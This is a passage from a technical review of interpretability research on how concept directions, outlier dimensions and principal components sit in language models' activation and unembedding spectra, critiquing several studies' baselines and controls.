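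In the spectra that Acharya and colleagues used, random directions score between −0.16 and −0.28. The 27 contrasts average −0.282, and the model average is negative in all 17 models. Their main significance test compares these averages with zero and gives a p-value of about four in a billion, but random directions would also pass it. The negative averages in all 17 models are therefore weak evidence that contrasts lie farther from the high-variance end than random directions do.

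The contrasts lie further towards the low-variance end than random directions on the same spectrum in 13 of the 17 models, with a mean gap of −0.082. About 70% of the headline score therefore comes from the shape of the spectrum. On average, the energy of a contrast lies 78% of the way along the cumulative variance, compared with 70% for a random direction.

If a coin toss decided the sign of each model's gap, 13 or more of the 17 models would have the expected sign about 2.5% of the time. But nine of the thirteen are Qwen models, which presumably share much of their training data and design. The gap has the expected sign in five of the eight model families. It averages −0.127 across the nine Qwen models and roughly −0.03 across the other eight models.

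| Model | Gini score, contrasts | Centre of mass, contrasts | Centre of mass, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −0.436 | 1.000 | 0.735 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.396 | 0.999 | 0.757 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.364 | 0.927 | 0.849 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.359 | 1.000 | 0.783 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | −0.216 | 0.938 | 0.723 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.199 | 0.908 | 0.792 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.159 | 0.771 | 0.771 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.140 | 0.738 | 0.748 |
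| OLMoE-1B-7B | −0.076 | 0.620 | 0.736 |

The last four rows are the exceptions. OLMoE has a negative Gini score and so counts among the 17, but its contrasts are clearly nearer the high-variance end than random directions are. In Mistral-7B, the median position is well past the random one but the average position is not, so a typical contrast there must have about half its energy near the bottom of the spectrum and much of the rest near the top.

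Acharya and colleagues also argue that the shape of the spectrum cannot explain the placement, because across models the centre of mass of the contrasts does not correlate with that of random directions (r = 0.019). This result adds little support, because a correlation would be hard to detect when the random values cover only a narrow range and ten of the 17 contrast values are above 0.95, close to the maximum of 1.

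### What the contrasts may have in common

In some models the effect is large enough to need its own explanation. The centre of mass in Qwen3-4B is 0.994, so half of a typical contrast's energy lies in the directions that hold the last 0.6% of the variance. Those directions all fall within the bottom tenth of the spectrum, which holds 2.4% of the variance. The bottom tenth therefore contains more than half of the contrast's energy, compared with 10% for a random direction.

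Qwen3-8B is even more extreme: half the energy has a centre of mass that rounds to 1.000. The overall average position is 0.859, so the other half must average about 0.72, close to the 0.71 of a random direction. In this model, a contrast looks like an even mixture of a vector at the very bottom of the spectrum and a random vector.

The twenty-seven contrasts are unrelated, so their meanings are unlikely to explain the pattern they share. Outlier dimensions could explain it. Suppose a few directions of the residual stream take very large and variable values for all words. The unembedding matrix must give those directions small weights to keep them from swamping the output scores, which puts them at the bottom of the unembedding spectrum. The difference between any two words' activations would then have a large component along those directions, whether the words were related, like *walk* and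 *walked*, or unrelated, like *walk* and *teapot*.

Random word pairs would test whether this low position in the spectrum is specific to concepts. If the activation differences between unrelated words lie as low as the concept contrasts do, the position is a property of activations in general. Acharya and colleagues ran this control for vocabulary vectors, but for activations they report only the comparison with random directions.

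The change with depth is also easier to interpret alongside the score for random directions, which is about −0.20. Averaged over models, the contrasts score −0.009 at the embedding, −0.171 after the first block, −0.295 halfway through the network and −0.277 at the end. They are therefore well above the random level at the embedding, slightly above it after the first block, and below it only in later blocks. Acharya and colleagues describe the contrasts as leaning towards the low-variance end from the first blocks onwards, but a block that added material without favouring either end of the spectrum would be enough to explain the drop across the first block.

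### Grammar lies as low as meaning

Acharya and colleagues conclude that word meanings lie in the low-variance part of the spectrum and suggest that syntax lies in the high-variance part. The 27 contrasts allow a direct check because they include both grammatical and semantic distinctions. Ten concern verb forms, six concern other grammatical distinctions, seven are semantic, and four are language pairs.

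All four groups have negative scores in all 17 models. Acharya and colleagues found no significant difference between most pairs of groups, and comparing verb forms with semantic contrasts gave a p-value of 0.73. The semantic contrasts average −0.278, almost the same as the −0.282 for all 27. They lie slightly nearer the high-variance end than the full set in ten models and slightly further from it in seven. The largest differences are in the two Gemma models, where the semantic contrasts are about 0.05 nearer the high-variance end, contrary to the hypothesis.

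Because seven semantic contrasts is a small sample, the team added 15 more, including synonyms, antonyms, and animals paired with their sounds or shelters. These also averaged −0.278. This makes it less likely that the original word lists were unusual, but it does not change where the grammatical and semantic directions lie in the spectrum.

A contrast between two forms of one verb does not lie at the high-variance end, or even higher than a contrast between an animal and its young, as we would expect if syntax sat at that end. The part-of-speech probes did slightly better on the top tenth in most models, but they tested whether a set of directions separates nouns from verbs, not where the difference between two forms of a verb lies. Part-of-speech information could therefore slightly favour the top of the spectrum while grammatical contrasts lie towards the bottom. If so, the dividing line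 does not run between syntax and semantics.

### The checks with autoencoders and probes

Subtracting the activations of paired words might itself push a concept direction toward the low-variance end of the spectrum. Paired words have much in common, and if what they share lies mostly along high-variance directions, subtraction removes it. Acharya and colleagues included sparse autoencoders and probes because neither method subtracts one set of activations from another.

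The autoencoder directions scored −0.230 in Gemma-2-2B with the single most responsive entry per contrast, and −0.240 with the top five. With the top five, they scored −0.276 in Gemma-2-9B and −0.193 in Llama-3.1-8B. The p-values are very small, but they again come from comparing the scores with zero, and all four scores fall within the range for random directions. The lowest score is from Gemma-2-9B, where random directions have the highest centre of mass of any model in the study, so the Gini score for random directions in that model is probably near the bottom of the range too. The autoencoder directions may therefore lie no lower in the spectrum than random directions.

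In Qwen2.5-3B the probe directions lie close to chance. They scored −0.185, compared with −0.175 for random directions on that spectrum and −0.272 for the difference of means, so they reproduce about a tenth of the gap between the two. In Llama-3.2-3B the probes scored −0.167, but in that model, as in three others, even the difference of means lies no lower than chance. In Gemma-2-9B the probes failed to learn most of the contrasts, and the team left those probes out.

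These checks show that negative scores can arise without subtraction, but a random direction would have shown that too. They don't show whether subtraction is responsible for the gap beyond chance, which is what needs explaining.

There is a further difficulty with using a probe's weights as a direction. In the earlier example of nouns and verbs, the classes averaged +1 and −1 along one direction, while along the other both the averages and the noise were ten times smaller. For noise of this kind the best linear classifier has weights

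$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$$

where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the class averages and $\Sigma$ is the covariance within a class. Dividing by the variance gives weights in the ratio 1 to 10, so 99% of the energy of the weight vector lies along the low-variance direction. The difference of means for the same data is (2, 0.2), which has 99% of its energy along the high-variance one. Two standard methods would place the same concept at opposite ends of the activation spectrum.

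Acharya and colleagues call their test conservative because their probes penalise large weights, which favours high-variance directions. A stronger penalty does favour these directions by turning the weights towards the difference of means. But it counteracts the division by variance, and which effect is larger depends on the strength of the penalty and the amount of data. Both effects also concern the variance of activations, whereas the Gini score uses the unembedding spectrum. A bias towards high-variance activations could lower the score as easily as raise it, so there is no basis for calling the test conservative.

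### Vocabulary contrasts lie at the other end

Acharya and colleagues also built each contrast without running the model, by averaging the differences between the unembedding vectors of paired words. These vocabulary contrasts scored above zero, averaging +0.090 over 11 models. In Gemma-2-2B, they scored +0.073, while the activation contrasts scored −0.389.

Some of this follows from the method, because the vocabulary contrasts come from the same vectors as the spectrum. The comparison with random word pairs controls for this. In four models, the differences between 1,000 random pairs of vocabulary vectors averaged between −0.07 and −0.12, while the contrasts averaged between +0.05 and +0.10. This result is better controlled than the one for activations, but it covers fewer models.

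This result is also expected. If half the items in a vocabulary differ from the other half by the same vector $c$, that difference alone adds $\|c\|^2/4$ to the variance of the vocabulary vectors along $c$. A systematic contrast such as grammatical number, which recurs across thousands of words, therefore helps create the high-variance directions of the unembedding spectrum, whereas the difference between two arbitrary words does not.

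The two placements can both hold because the two kinds of direction describe different things. The score of *cats* minus the score of *cat* is the dot product of the final vector with the difference between their unembedding vectors. A vocabulary contrast is therefore the direction in which the final vector has to move to change which of the two words scores higher. An activation contrast is the direction in which the vector moves when the input changes from one word to the other. Most of that movement may have little effect on the relative scores of *cat* and *cats* as the next token.

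Acharya and colleagues interpret the difference as a rotation, in which the network starts with concepts at the high-variance end and rotates them into the low-variance end as it processes text. The scores fit that interpretation, but they would also fit a network that leaves the original component in place and adds a larger one elsewhere.

Park and colleagues proposed in 2024 that concepts are best compared after rescaling the space so that all eigenvalues of the unembedding spectrum are equal. Acharya and colleagues originally set out to test whether this rescaling helps carry a concept direction from one language to another, using 17 models and four language pairs. The rescaling beat a plain rotation in 50.3% of comparisons, while a version with the true eigenvalues but randomly chosen eigenvectors did so in 51.0%. The true eigenvectors therefore gave no measurable help in matching concepts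 between languages.

### Concept vectors from stories vary more than random ones

*From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) found by direct measurement that activations vary more across tokens along concept vectors than along random directions.

Their concepts are much broader than word pairs. They listed 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as honesty and deception, and had two language models write 1,000 stories for each side of each pair, in five languages and ten genres. Each story is matched with one from the opposite side that has the same setting. The concept vector for a layer is the average residual-stream vector over the stories on one side minus the average over those on the other, excluding the first 50 tokens of every story.

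With this much text the vectors are very stable. Vectors computed from each half of a pair's stories have a cosine of at least 0.994. With eight stories per side, the cosine is only 0.39 to 0.47, so any contrast based on a handful of examples may be unreliable, even if word pairs are more tightly matched than stories. The error in a difference of means follows the activation spectrum, so it is largest along high-variance directions.

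For the variance test, Scherbakov and colleagues ran 32 held-out stories through Qwen3-8B. At each block they took about 1,000 directions, including 512 principal components, 64 concept vectors and a set of random vectors, and computed the variance of the tokens' projections onto each. Random directions and the directions of individual words that distinguish the two sides of a pair formed a low-variance group. Concept vectors were in a higher-variance group with the principal components.

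The random-direction baseline is the expected variance along a random direction, which equals the average of the eigenvalues. For the spectrum 7, 1, 1, 1, it is 2.5. In a steep spectrum most eigenvalues are below the average, so a direction with more variance than the baseline also has more variance than most of the principal components.

Scherbakov and colleagues measured variance because they wanted to know which directions survive the MLPs. They pushed the vector entering a block's MLP a small distance along a direction $d$ and recorded how far the output moved along the same direction:

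$$G(d) = \text{average over tokens of } \frac{\left(\text{MLP}(z + \varepsilon d) - \text{MLP}(z)\right)^\top d}{\varepsilon}$$

At block 10, the median MLP gain for random directions was −0.34, meaning that the MLP cancels about a third of a push along them. The median was −0.19 for concept vectors and about −0.08 for the dominant principal components. From block 6 to block 30, the rank correlation between gain and variance was mostly between 0.79 and 0.88. In the middle blocks, a concept vector's gain was almost identical to that of a principal component with the same variance, so the weaker cancellation seems to be associated with variance rather than with being a concept. MLPs may cancel less along directions where the stream already varies a lot, or the stream may vary more along those directions because MLPs cancel less there.

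High variance along these vectors is less surprising given how much they overlap. In Qwen3-8B, the participation ratio computed from the singular values of the 1,036 vectors is only 10.3, whereas the same number of vectors in unrelated directions would spread over hundreds of dimensions. The largest shared component, which contrasts trust and cooperation with sabotage and exploitation, accounts for 24% of the vectors' squared length. Any collection of stories varies in how kindly its characters behave, so its tokens will vary along most of these vectors, whichever concept each is named after.

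The shared component comes from more than a few distinctive words. For ten pairs, Scherbakov and colleagues replaced the 60 most distinctive words with neutral nouns and extracted the vectors again. Eight of the ten new vectors had a cosine of 0.94 to 0.98 with the originals, and the lowest was 0.78.

### How both results can be true

Both studies include Qwen3-8B. On the unembedding spectrum, its word contrasts score −0.359, compared with −0.207 for random directions, but its concept vectors vary more than random ones on story text. Three differences between the studies could explain the discrepancy.

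The first difference is which spectrum is used. Activations can vary a great deal along a direction at the low-variance end of the unembedding spectrum. Such directions are useful because they can carry information from layer to layer without disturbing the next prediction. If most concept directions are of this type, there is no conflict.

The choice of concepts could matter just as much, since honesty and deception affect a whole story while *cat* and *cats* differ in one token. In the story data, activations varied no more along the directions of individual marker words than along random directions, so the difference between broad concepts and single words appears even within one study and on one spectrum. Word-level contrasts might therefore have low activation variance too.

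The story vectors also average over hundreds of tokens, which favours topic and tone, whereas most words in the word pairs are single tokens. These averages leave out the first 50 tokens of each story, which excludes the position where massive activations usually occur. Acharya and colleagues took their directions from the last layer, but the variance measurements come from blocks 6 to 30 of 36.

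Projecting both sets of concept vectors onto both spectra at the same layer of Qwen3-8B would separate these explanations. Acharya and colleagues note that activation spectra may reveal additional structure. The test should include the grammatical word pairs, because Scherbakov and colleagues' result does not show whether grammatical contrasts would vary less or more than semantic ones. They chose their pairs for AI safety research, and these mostly concern character, conduct and reasoning.

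### The direction of the predicted token

In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda measured where the unembedding vector of a model's predicted token lies in the activation spectrum by comparing it with the main axes along which activations vary from prompt to prompt. The activations came from the last token of each prompt, at every layer, in ten instruction-tuned models. For each prompt, Guda used the same vector at every layer, so early-layer activations were compared with a prediction the model had not yet made.

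| Prompts | Mean angle over all layers | Angle at the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 224 questions with one-token answers | 83.8° | about 73° |
| 96 story openings | 86.7° | about 82° |
| 84 varied prompts, including code and several languages | 85.8° | about 81° |

Guda finds it striking that the predicted token's direction is nearly perpendicular to the main axes, given that the whole stream feeds into the unembedding matrix. Guda proposes that models keep their most variable computation in directions that have little effect on the prediction.

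A random direction, however, would typically be even closer to 90° from a fixed axis. The average absolute cosine between the two is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi d)}$, which gives an average angle between 89.1° and 89.5° for these models' widths of 2,880 to 8,192 dimensions. If the reported angles are between the prediction direction and single axes, the prediction direction is closer to those axes than a random direction would typically be. At 83.8°, 1.2% of its squared length lies along the axis, about fifty times the 0.024% expected for a random direction in 4,096 dimensions.

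A direction this close to perpendicular can still have high variance. If one axis held 90% of the variance and the prediction direction lay at 83.8° to it, about 1% of the total variance would fall along the prediction direction. That is more than 40 times the average per dimension in a 4,096-dimensional model.

The paper's term "mean principal angle" could also mean the angle to a subspace spanned by several axes, which would change the value expected by chance. On average, a random direction in $d$ dimensions has $k/d$ of its squared length in a subspace spanned by $k$ axes. With 40 axes in 4,096 dimensions, that corresponds to an angle of 84.3°, so the averages over layers could be exactly what chance predicts.

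The 73° angle at the last layer is harder to attribute to chance under either reading. Even in the narrowest models, a random direction would need a subspace of about 246 axes to make an angle that small, and 224 prompts can define at most 223. A smaller angle makes sense at the last layer because these questions have answers such as *Yes* and *No*, and by then much of the difference between prompts should be in which answer the model predicts. None of the angles shows that the prediction direction lies further from the main axes than a random direction would.

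A single token's unembedding vector may also be the wrong vector to measure. As Guda notes, the choice of token depends on its margin over the competitors, which depends on differences between unembedding vectors. A component that all the vectors share changes the angle of each one but not the choice of token. The direction from the runner-up to the winner would not contain that component. Guda's other analyses, which sort the rest of the stream after removing the prediction direction, have a similar gap. The paper lists repeating them with another token's direction, or a random one, as a comparison still to be made.

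## Removing, keeping and adding activity along parts of the spectrum

Activations can vary a great deal along a direction, and a probe can read a property from it, even if the direction has no effect on what the model predicts. To test for an effect, researchers change the activity along the direction, let the remaining layers run and measure how the predictions change.

For small changes, a short calculation shows what the effect depends on. Let $a$ be a token's coefficient along a direction, measured from the average. Deleting the direction sets $a$ to zero. The predicted probabilities then change by roughly $\tfrac12 a^2 s$, where $s$ is the output's sensitivity to that direction at that token. (The change here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.) With bars for averages over tokens,

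$$\text{average effect} \;\approx\; \tfrac12\,\overline{a^2 s} \;\approx\; \tfrac12\;\overline{a^2}\;\overline{s}$$

The average of $a^2$ is the variance, so the last expression is Salfati's rule that importance equals variance times sensitivity. But the second step assumes that sensitivity is unrelated to the size of the coefficient, which is false when there are massive activations. Each layer normalises its input, so a vector 100 times as long as the others has a sensitivity $s$ about 10,000 times smaller. Suppose one token in 100 has a coefficient of ±1,000 and a sensitivity of 0.0001, while the rest have coefficients of ±1 and a sensitivity of 1. The variance times the average sensitivity is about 9,900, but the average of $a^2 s$ is about 2, so the rule would overstate the direction's importance by a factor of about 5,000.

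### Keeping only the high-variance directions

In the test that kept only GPT-2's highest-variance directions in blocks 3 to 8, Salfati computed the principal components from 32 passages of 256 tokens and measured perplexity on 16 others. The last column gives the loss, the natural logarithm of perplexity, in nats. Guessing uniformly among the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary would give a loss of 10.8.

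| Directions kept | Share of variance | Perplexity | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 | 8.14 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 | 6.26 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 | 4.98 |
| 768 (all) | 100% | 47 | 3.85 |

Keeping only the directions that hold 99% of the variance therefore ruins GPT-2. The experiment does not show that low-variance directions matter more than high-variance ones, because Salfati did not measure perplexity after removing the top directions or after replacing them with 256 random ones. Salfati also applied the projection to six consecutive blocks, so each block after the first received input that earlier projections had already damaged.

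The percentages in the table are also misleading because the first token of each passage supplies most of the variance. Delisle and Tan found that in the middle block of GPT-2, the first principal component holds 97% of the variance and the next 64 explain only 46% of the remainder. Together, these 65 components cover more than 98% of the total variance. A projection that keeps "99% of the variance" can therefore discard much of what distinguishes one ordinary token from another. Ranking directions by their variance across ordinary tokens alone might be a much better guide to which ones the model needs.

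Salfati's second argument uses canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds directions in two sets of vectors along which the values are most strongly correlated. In Mistral 7B, Salfati compared the 128 directions at block 15 that best predicted the final block's output with the 128 highest-variance directions. The two sets overlapped by only 4%, which Salfati takes as evidence that variance and predictive value are almost unrelated. If overlap means the average squared cosine, two random sets of 128 directions in 4,096 dimensions would overlap by 128/4,096, or about 3%. The predictive directions would then overlap with the high-variance ones about as much as random directions do.

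The predictive directions may also be unreliable. With 8,192 tokens and two sets of 4,096 coordinates, plain CCA would find a perfect correlation even in random noise. Salfati added a penalty that reduces this problem but may not remove it.

### How uneven sensitivity is

Salfati found that sensitivity is roughly even across GPT-2's directions by adding noise along one principal component at a time and recording the change in the log-probability of the next token. The noise had a standard deviation of 1% of the length of each token's vector. The longest vectors therefore received the largest disturbances, so this measure does not reflect their low sensitivity to a shift of fixed size. Salfati's formula combines this sensitivity with variances that are not scaled by vector length, so the two factors do not form a consistent measure.

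A different test found sensitivity to be extremely uneven. Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers*, computed the most sensitive directions for each context instead of testing principal components. Let $J$ be the matrix that describes how the output scores respond to small changes in the residual stream, and let $p$ be the vector of predicted probabilities. They define

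$$K = J^\top F J, \qquad F = \text{diag}(p) - pp^\top$$

A small change $v$ in the stream shifts the predicted probabilities by a KL divergence of about $\tfrac12 v^\top K v$, where $v^\top K v$ is the variance of the resulting score changes, with each vocabulary item weighted by its probability. If $v$ raises every score by the same amount, this variance is zero and the prediction does not change. The same score changes have less effect when the model is confident. Suppose the model is choosing between two tokens, and $v$ raises one score by 0.1 and lowers the other by 0.1. The divergence is 0.005 nats if the tokens are equally likely, but 0.0018 nats if their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1.

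The prediction is most sensitive to changes along the eigenvectors of $K$ with the largest eigenvalues. Mudarisov and colleagues perturbed the stream by equal amounts within the span of these eigenvectors and perpendicular to it. Perturbations within the span changed the output by orders of magnitude more at almost every layer in every model they tested, and the gap usually widened towards the end of the network. The participation ratio of $K$'s eigenvalues rose with depth but stayed far below the width of the stream.

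Some difference is inevitable because they chose the directions for their effect on the output, so only its size is informative. The difference is compatible with Salfati's even sensitivities because a principal component is usually a mixture of sensitive and insensitive directions. In two dimensions, suppose the output has a sensitivity of 100 along (1, 1) and 0 along (1, −1). Both coordinate axes then have a sensitivity of 50, so a researcher who tested only the axes would find no unevenness. The sensitive directions can also change from one context to the next, so averaging over contexts makes sensitivity look more even than it is for any single prediction.

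$K$ measures changes in the model's own prediction. For the loss on the token that actually came next, Mudarisov and colleagues found that the first-order gradient term mattered much more than this second-order term, so some small changes raise the loss while the opposite changes lower it. They did not rank the sensitive directions by activation variance, so their results don't show whether these directions have high or low variance. Computing $u_i^\top K u_i$ for each principal component $u_i$, token by token, would connect the spectrum of $K$ to that of the activations.

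### Deleting the first principal component

The most informative deletion experiment changes just one direction. In the middle block of eight models, Delisle and Tan replaced every token's coefficient along the first principal component (PC1) with a single average from other articles. A second version used a separate average for each token position. For comparison, they also deleted the second component (PC2) and random directions. The table gives the loss in nats per token.

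| Model | Intact | PC1 deleted | PC1 set to position average | PC2 deleted | Random direction deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.93 | 4.73 | 3.93 | 4.22 | 3.94 |
| Pythia-160M | 3.98 | 4.20 | 4.05 | 4.00 | 3.99 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.15 | 3.69 | 3.29 | 3.17 | 3.16 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.97 | 3.38 | 3.27 | 3.05 | 2.97 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.60 | 4.61 | 2.60 | 2.75 | 2.60 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.58 | 8.44 | 4.44 | 2.58 | 2.59 |
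| Gemma-2-2B | 3.00 | 3.19 | 3.01 | 2.98 | 3.01 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.76 | 3.09 | 2.76 | 2.67 | 2.76 |

Deleting PC1 harms every model, so high-variance directions can be useful. In Llama, it multiplies perplexity by about 7.5. Restoring only PC1's average value at each position removes all of the added loss, even though these averages are the same for every text and so carry no information about what a particular text says. The later layers rely on a large value at the start of the text, but they don't need PC1 to distinguish one text from another. The same is true of GPT-2 and both Gemma models, where the position averages remove at least 98% of the added loss.

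In Qwen, the position averages remove only 68% of the added loss, probably because its massive activations also occur at later positions, which differ between texts. Its PC1 share is still 99.7% without the first position. For example, if the fortieth token has a coefficient of 10,000 in one text out of 100 and close to zero in the others, the position average is about 100. Using that average removes 99% of the large value in the one text and gives the other 99 texts a coefficient of about 100 instead of nearly zero. Massive activations at later positions could also explain the partial repair in the Pythia models, which ranges from 26% to 74%.

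In these models, PC1 must therefore carry some information about the text, if only about which tokens have massive activations. This information may not involve word meaning or grammar, since the tokens could be full stops and line breaks that serve as attention sinks. Replacing each such token's PC1 value with the average for tokens of its kind would show whether more specific information matters.

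#### What can be read from PC1

Delisle and Tan also tried to predict various quantities from PC1 alone. Linear regression on PC1 explained at most 1.4% of the variation in the current token's log frequency, while the rest of the activation explained at least 91%. For the model's uncertainty about the next token, PC1 explained at most 6%, and the rest about 60% to 78%.

Results were similar on four text-classification tasks covering sentiment, news topic and emotion. Accuracy with PC1 alone averaged 38% to 40%, slightly above the roughly 35% expected from guessing. Removing PC1 from the full activation changed accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. The direction with most of the variance therefore contributes almost nothing to classifying these kinds of meaning. Delisle and Tan did not run the same comparison for part of speech or parse structure.

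In the regressions, a few enormous values determine the fitted line and hide any pattern among the other tokens. In Pythia-1.4B, the regression explained only 0.2% of the variation in log frequency, but the size of the PC1 coefficient had a rank correlation of about 0.54 with token frequency, so PC1 does reflect frequency to some extent. The position averages are better evidence on whether the model uses such differences, because they remove these differences and everything else specific to the text, and Llama's loss stays the same.

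#### Deleting the direction at its source

Delisle and Tan also removed PC1 from the output of one MLP at a time in layers before the middle block, choosing the MLPs that wrote most strongly along it. Doing this at layer 1 of Llama raised the loss from 2.60 to 10.91, close to the 11.8 of uniform guessing. Restoring the original PC1 coefficient at the middle block lowered the loss only to 10.82. In Qwen, the same procedure at layer 3 raised the loss to 10.11, and restoring the coefficient later did not reduce it.

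Most of the damage must therefore occur in the layers in between, which run without the massive activation. Deleting a direction at the middle block measures only how much the second half of the network still depends on it, so it can greatly understate how much the whole model does. In GPT-2 and the Gemma models, removing PC1 from either of the two selected MLPs changed the loss by less than 0.02, so neither MLP alone is essential in those models.

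### Outlier dimensions and frequent words

Delisle and Tan's deletions at the middle block left the average vector in place. Setting a coordinate to zero also removes its average, which makes a large difference if the coordinate has a large value for nearly every token. Such coordinates are common at the very end of the network. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) studied them in eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

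They gave each model 50,000 passages of 100 words and recorded the final vector, which the model uses to predict the next token. They counted a coordinate as an outlier dimension if its median value across passages was among the most extreme 1% of all values in that layer. Between 4 and 38 coordinates per model met this criterion, out of several thousand. The table shows what happened when they set these coordinates to zero.

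| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy, intact | Accuracy, set to zero | Distinct tokens predicted, intact | Distinct tokens, set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 7,504 | 11,116 |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 6,334 | 7,098 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 8,034 | 12,030 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 8,317 | 13,320 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 8,171 | 11,233 |
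| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 7,911 | 9,026 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 8,229 | 8,539 |
| StableLM-2-12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 8,029 | 1,821 |

Setting the same number of random coordinates to zero never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points. Removing the outlier dimensions made predictions more varied in the first five models because they chose common words less often. It barely affected OPT and Gemma, and it made StableLM's predictions less varied, so the link with frequent words holds in five of the eight models. When Macocco and colleagues instead kept only the 36 outlier dimensions of Pythia-12B, the model predicted *the* for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages and was right 4.7% of the time.

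No layers remain after this point, so the effect can be traced exactly. Each token's score is a sum over coordinates, which splits into a part from the outlier dimensions and a part from the rest. In Pythia-12B, the outlier dimensions add about 5 to the score of *the*, even in passages where the model predicts *States*. Adding 5 to one score multiplies that token's odds against an unaffected token by about 150. The model still predicts *States* because the other 5,084 coordinates give it a large enough advantage to outweigh this. Macocco and colleagues conclude that the outlier dimensions act like a constant term that raises the scores of frequent words, while the other coordinates adjust the prediction to the context.

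A coordinate that was exactly 50 for every token would have no variance, so it would lie at the low-variance end of the centred activation spectrum, yet setting it to zero could change thousands of predictions. In the uncentred spectrum, it could lie near the top. Macocco and colleagues' experiment is therefore mainly about the common offset, the first of the two meanings of anisotropy. Replacing each outlier dimension with its average instead of zero would show how much of the lost accuracy comes from variation in that dimension.

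The outlier dimensions favour tokens that include *the*, *a*, *in*, *and* and the comma. They favour *the* even where grammar rules it out, which fits word frequency much better than syntax. Pythia favours frequent words before it has many of these dimensions. At step 500 of training, it already predicted words such as *the* and *of* too often, but it had only one outlier dimension, and zeroing that one left accuracy unchanged. The dimensions became numerous around steps 3,000 to 4,000, and by step 16,000 zeroing them reduced accuracy by 3.3 points.

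The pattern may not extend to encoders. Macocco and colleagues note that Puccetti and colleagues (2022) found the opposite in BERT, where removing extreme dimensions tended to shift predictions toward more frequent words. The two studies also selected dimensions by different criteria.

### Removing the top components from a chat model

Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, read the text that a model wrote after they removed its top components. Loss and accuracy do not show what kind of information such a deletion removes. The researchers used Llama-2-7B-Chat and multiple-choice questions about everyday science. At layer 12, where the model's vectors change sharply between neighbouring layers, they computed principal components from the last token of each question, removed the leading ones from that token's vector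 and let the model answer.

Removing the first component mostly changed the format of the answers. In 62% of them, the model dropped or altered a stock opening such as "Sure! Here is the response". Another 21% had other wording changes, and 17% were identical to the original. Overall, 87% kept their meaning. When the first three components were removed, the model discussed every option in turn before choosing, and removing ten changed little more. Removing components at layer 6 or layer 20 did not affect the final answers.

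Liu, Hsiung and colleagues conclude that the first component determines the format, and that the second and third help turn reasons into a conclusion. The evidence for the first claim is better, because the second relies on a case study. The change in format also has a simpler explanation. The model predicts the first word of its answer from the last token of the question, so a small disturbance there could replace "Sure" with another opening, and the rest of the answer would follow from that word. Removing a random direction with equally large coefficients would show whether the first component has a special role.

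These components are not comparable with Delisle and Tan's PC1, because the data include only last tokens and so leave out the massive activation at the start of the sequence. Without it, the leading direction seems to separate different ways of beginning an answer, which is neither word meaning nor syntax in the usual sense. This suggests that the high-variance end can contain whatever differs most among the chosen texts and positions.

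### Adding a concept's high-variance or low-variance part

Researchers can also add activity along a direction, which they call steering. For example, adding a vector for *plural* may make a model more likely to write plural nouns, but adding too much of it makes the text incoherent. Acharya and colleagues tested which part of a concept direction harms fluency more. They split each of their 27 word-pair directions into a part in the top tenth of the unembedding spectrum and a part in the bottom tenth. They then added one part or the other at four layers in the second half of the network and measured perplexity on ten Wikipedia passages.

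At high strengths, both parts severely degraded the model's predictions. In Mistral-7B at strength 5, the high-variance part raised perplexity by about 18,000% and the low-variance part by about 59,000%. Acharya and colleagues therefore kept only the 13 of 30 combinations of model and strength in which both increases were below 1,000%. The table shows the setting with the strongest effect in each model.

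| Model | Strength | Perplexity increase, high-variance part | Perplexity increase, low-variance part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 20 | 4.8% | 1.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 383% | 223% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1 | 4.6% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5 | 2.4% | 1.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 5.6% | 5.1% |

The high-variance part did significantly more harm in seven of the 13 settings, covering every model except Mistral. None of the 13 showed a significant difference in the other direction. The main weakness is that Acharya and colleagues chose the 1,000% limit after seeing the results. The limit applies regardless of which part did more harm, but it excludes the only significant reversal in all the tests, in Qwen2.5-3B at strength 20. Ignoring a comparison between two ruined models is reasonable, but a new experiment with strengths chosen in advance would be more convincing, especially since the significance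 tests don't correct for the 30 comparisons. With a stricter limit of 100%, five settings remained significant, all in the same direction.

Even if the difference is real, it may have little to do with concepts. The output scores are most sensitive to the high-variance end of the unembedding spectrum, so adding any vector there, even a random one, should disturb predictions more. The top tenth of the spectrum holds at least ten times as much variance as the bottom tenth. If the added vectors reached the output unchanged, one in the top tenth should therefore change the scores at least ten times as much, measured by the average square, as one of equal length in the bottom tenth. The perplexity differences were far smaller, with ratios between 1.1 and 2.7, so either the later layers alter the added vectors considerably or the low-variance parts were longer. Splitting random vectors in the same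 way would give the baseline this test needs.

The test is also weak evidence about syntax, because any kind of error raises perplexity. A model that wrote about the wrong topic in perfect grammar would score badly too. Acharya and colleagues suggest steering with only the low-variance part of the vector to protect fluency, but they say they have not tested whether this changes the concept as effectively as using the whole vector. If the low-variance part has less effect on everything, the gain in fluency is of little use.

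None of these experiments directly tests the hypothesis. A direct test would delete equally large parts of the activation spectrum, leave massive activations intact, and compare errors in word meaning with errors in grammatical agreement.

### Spectra of weights and of loss curvature

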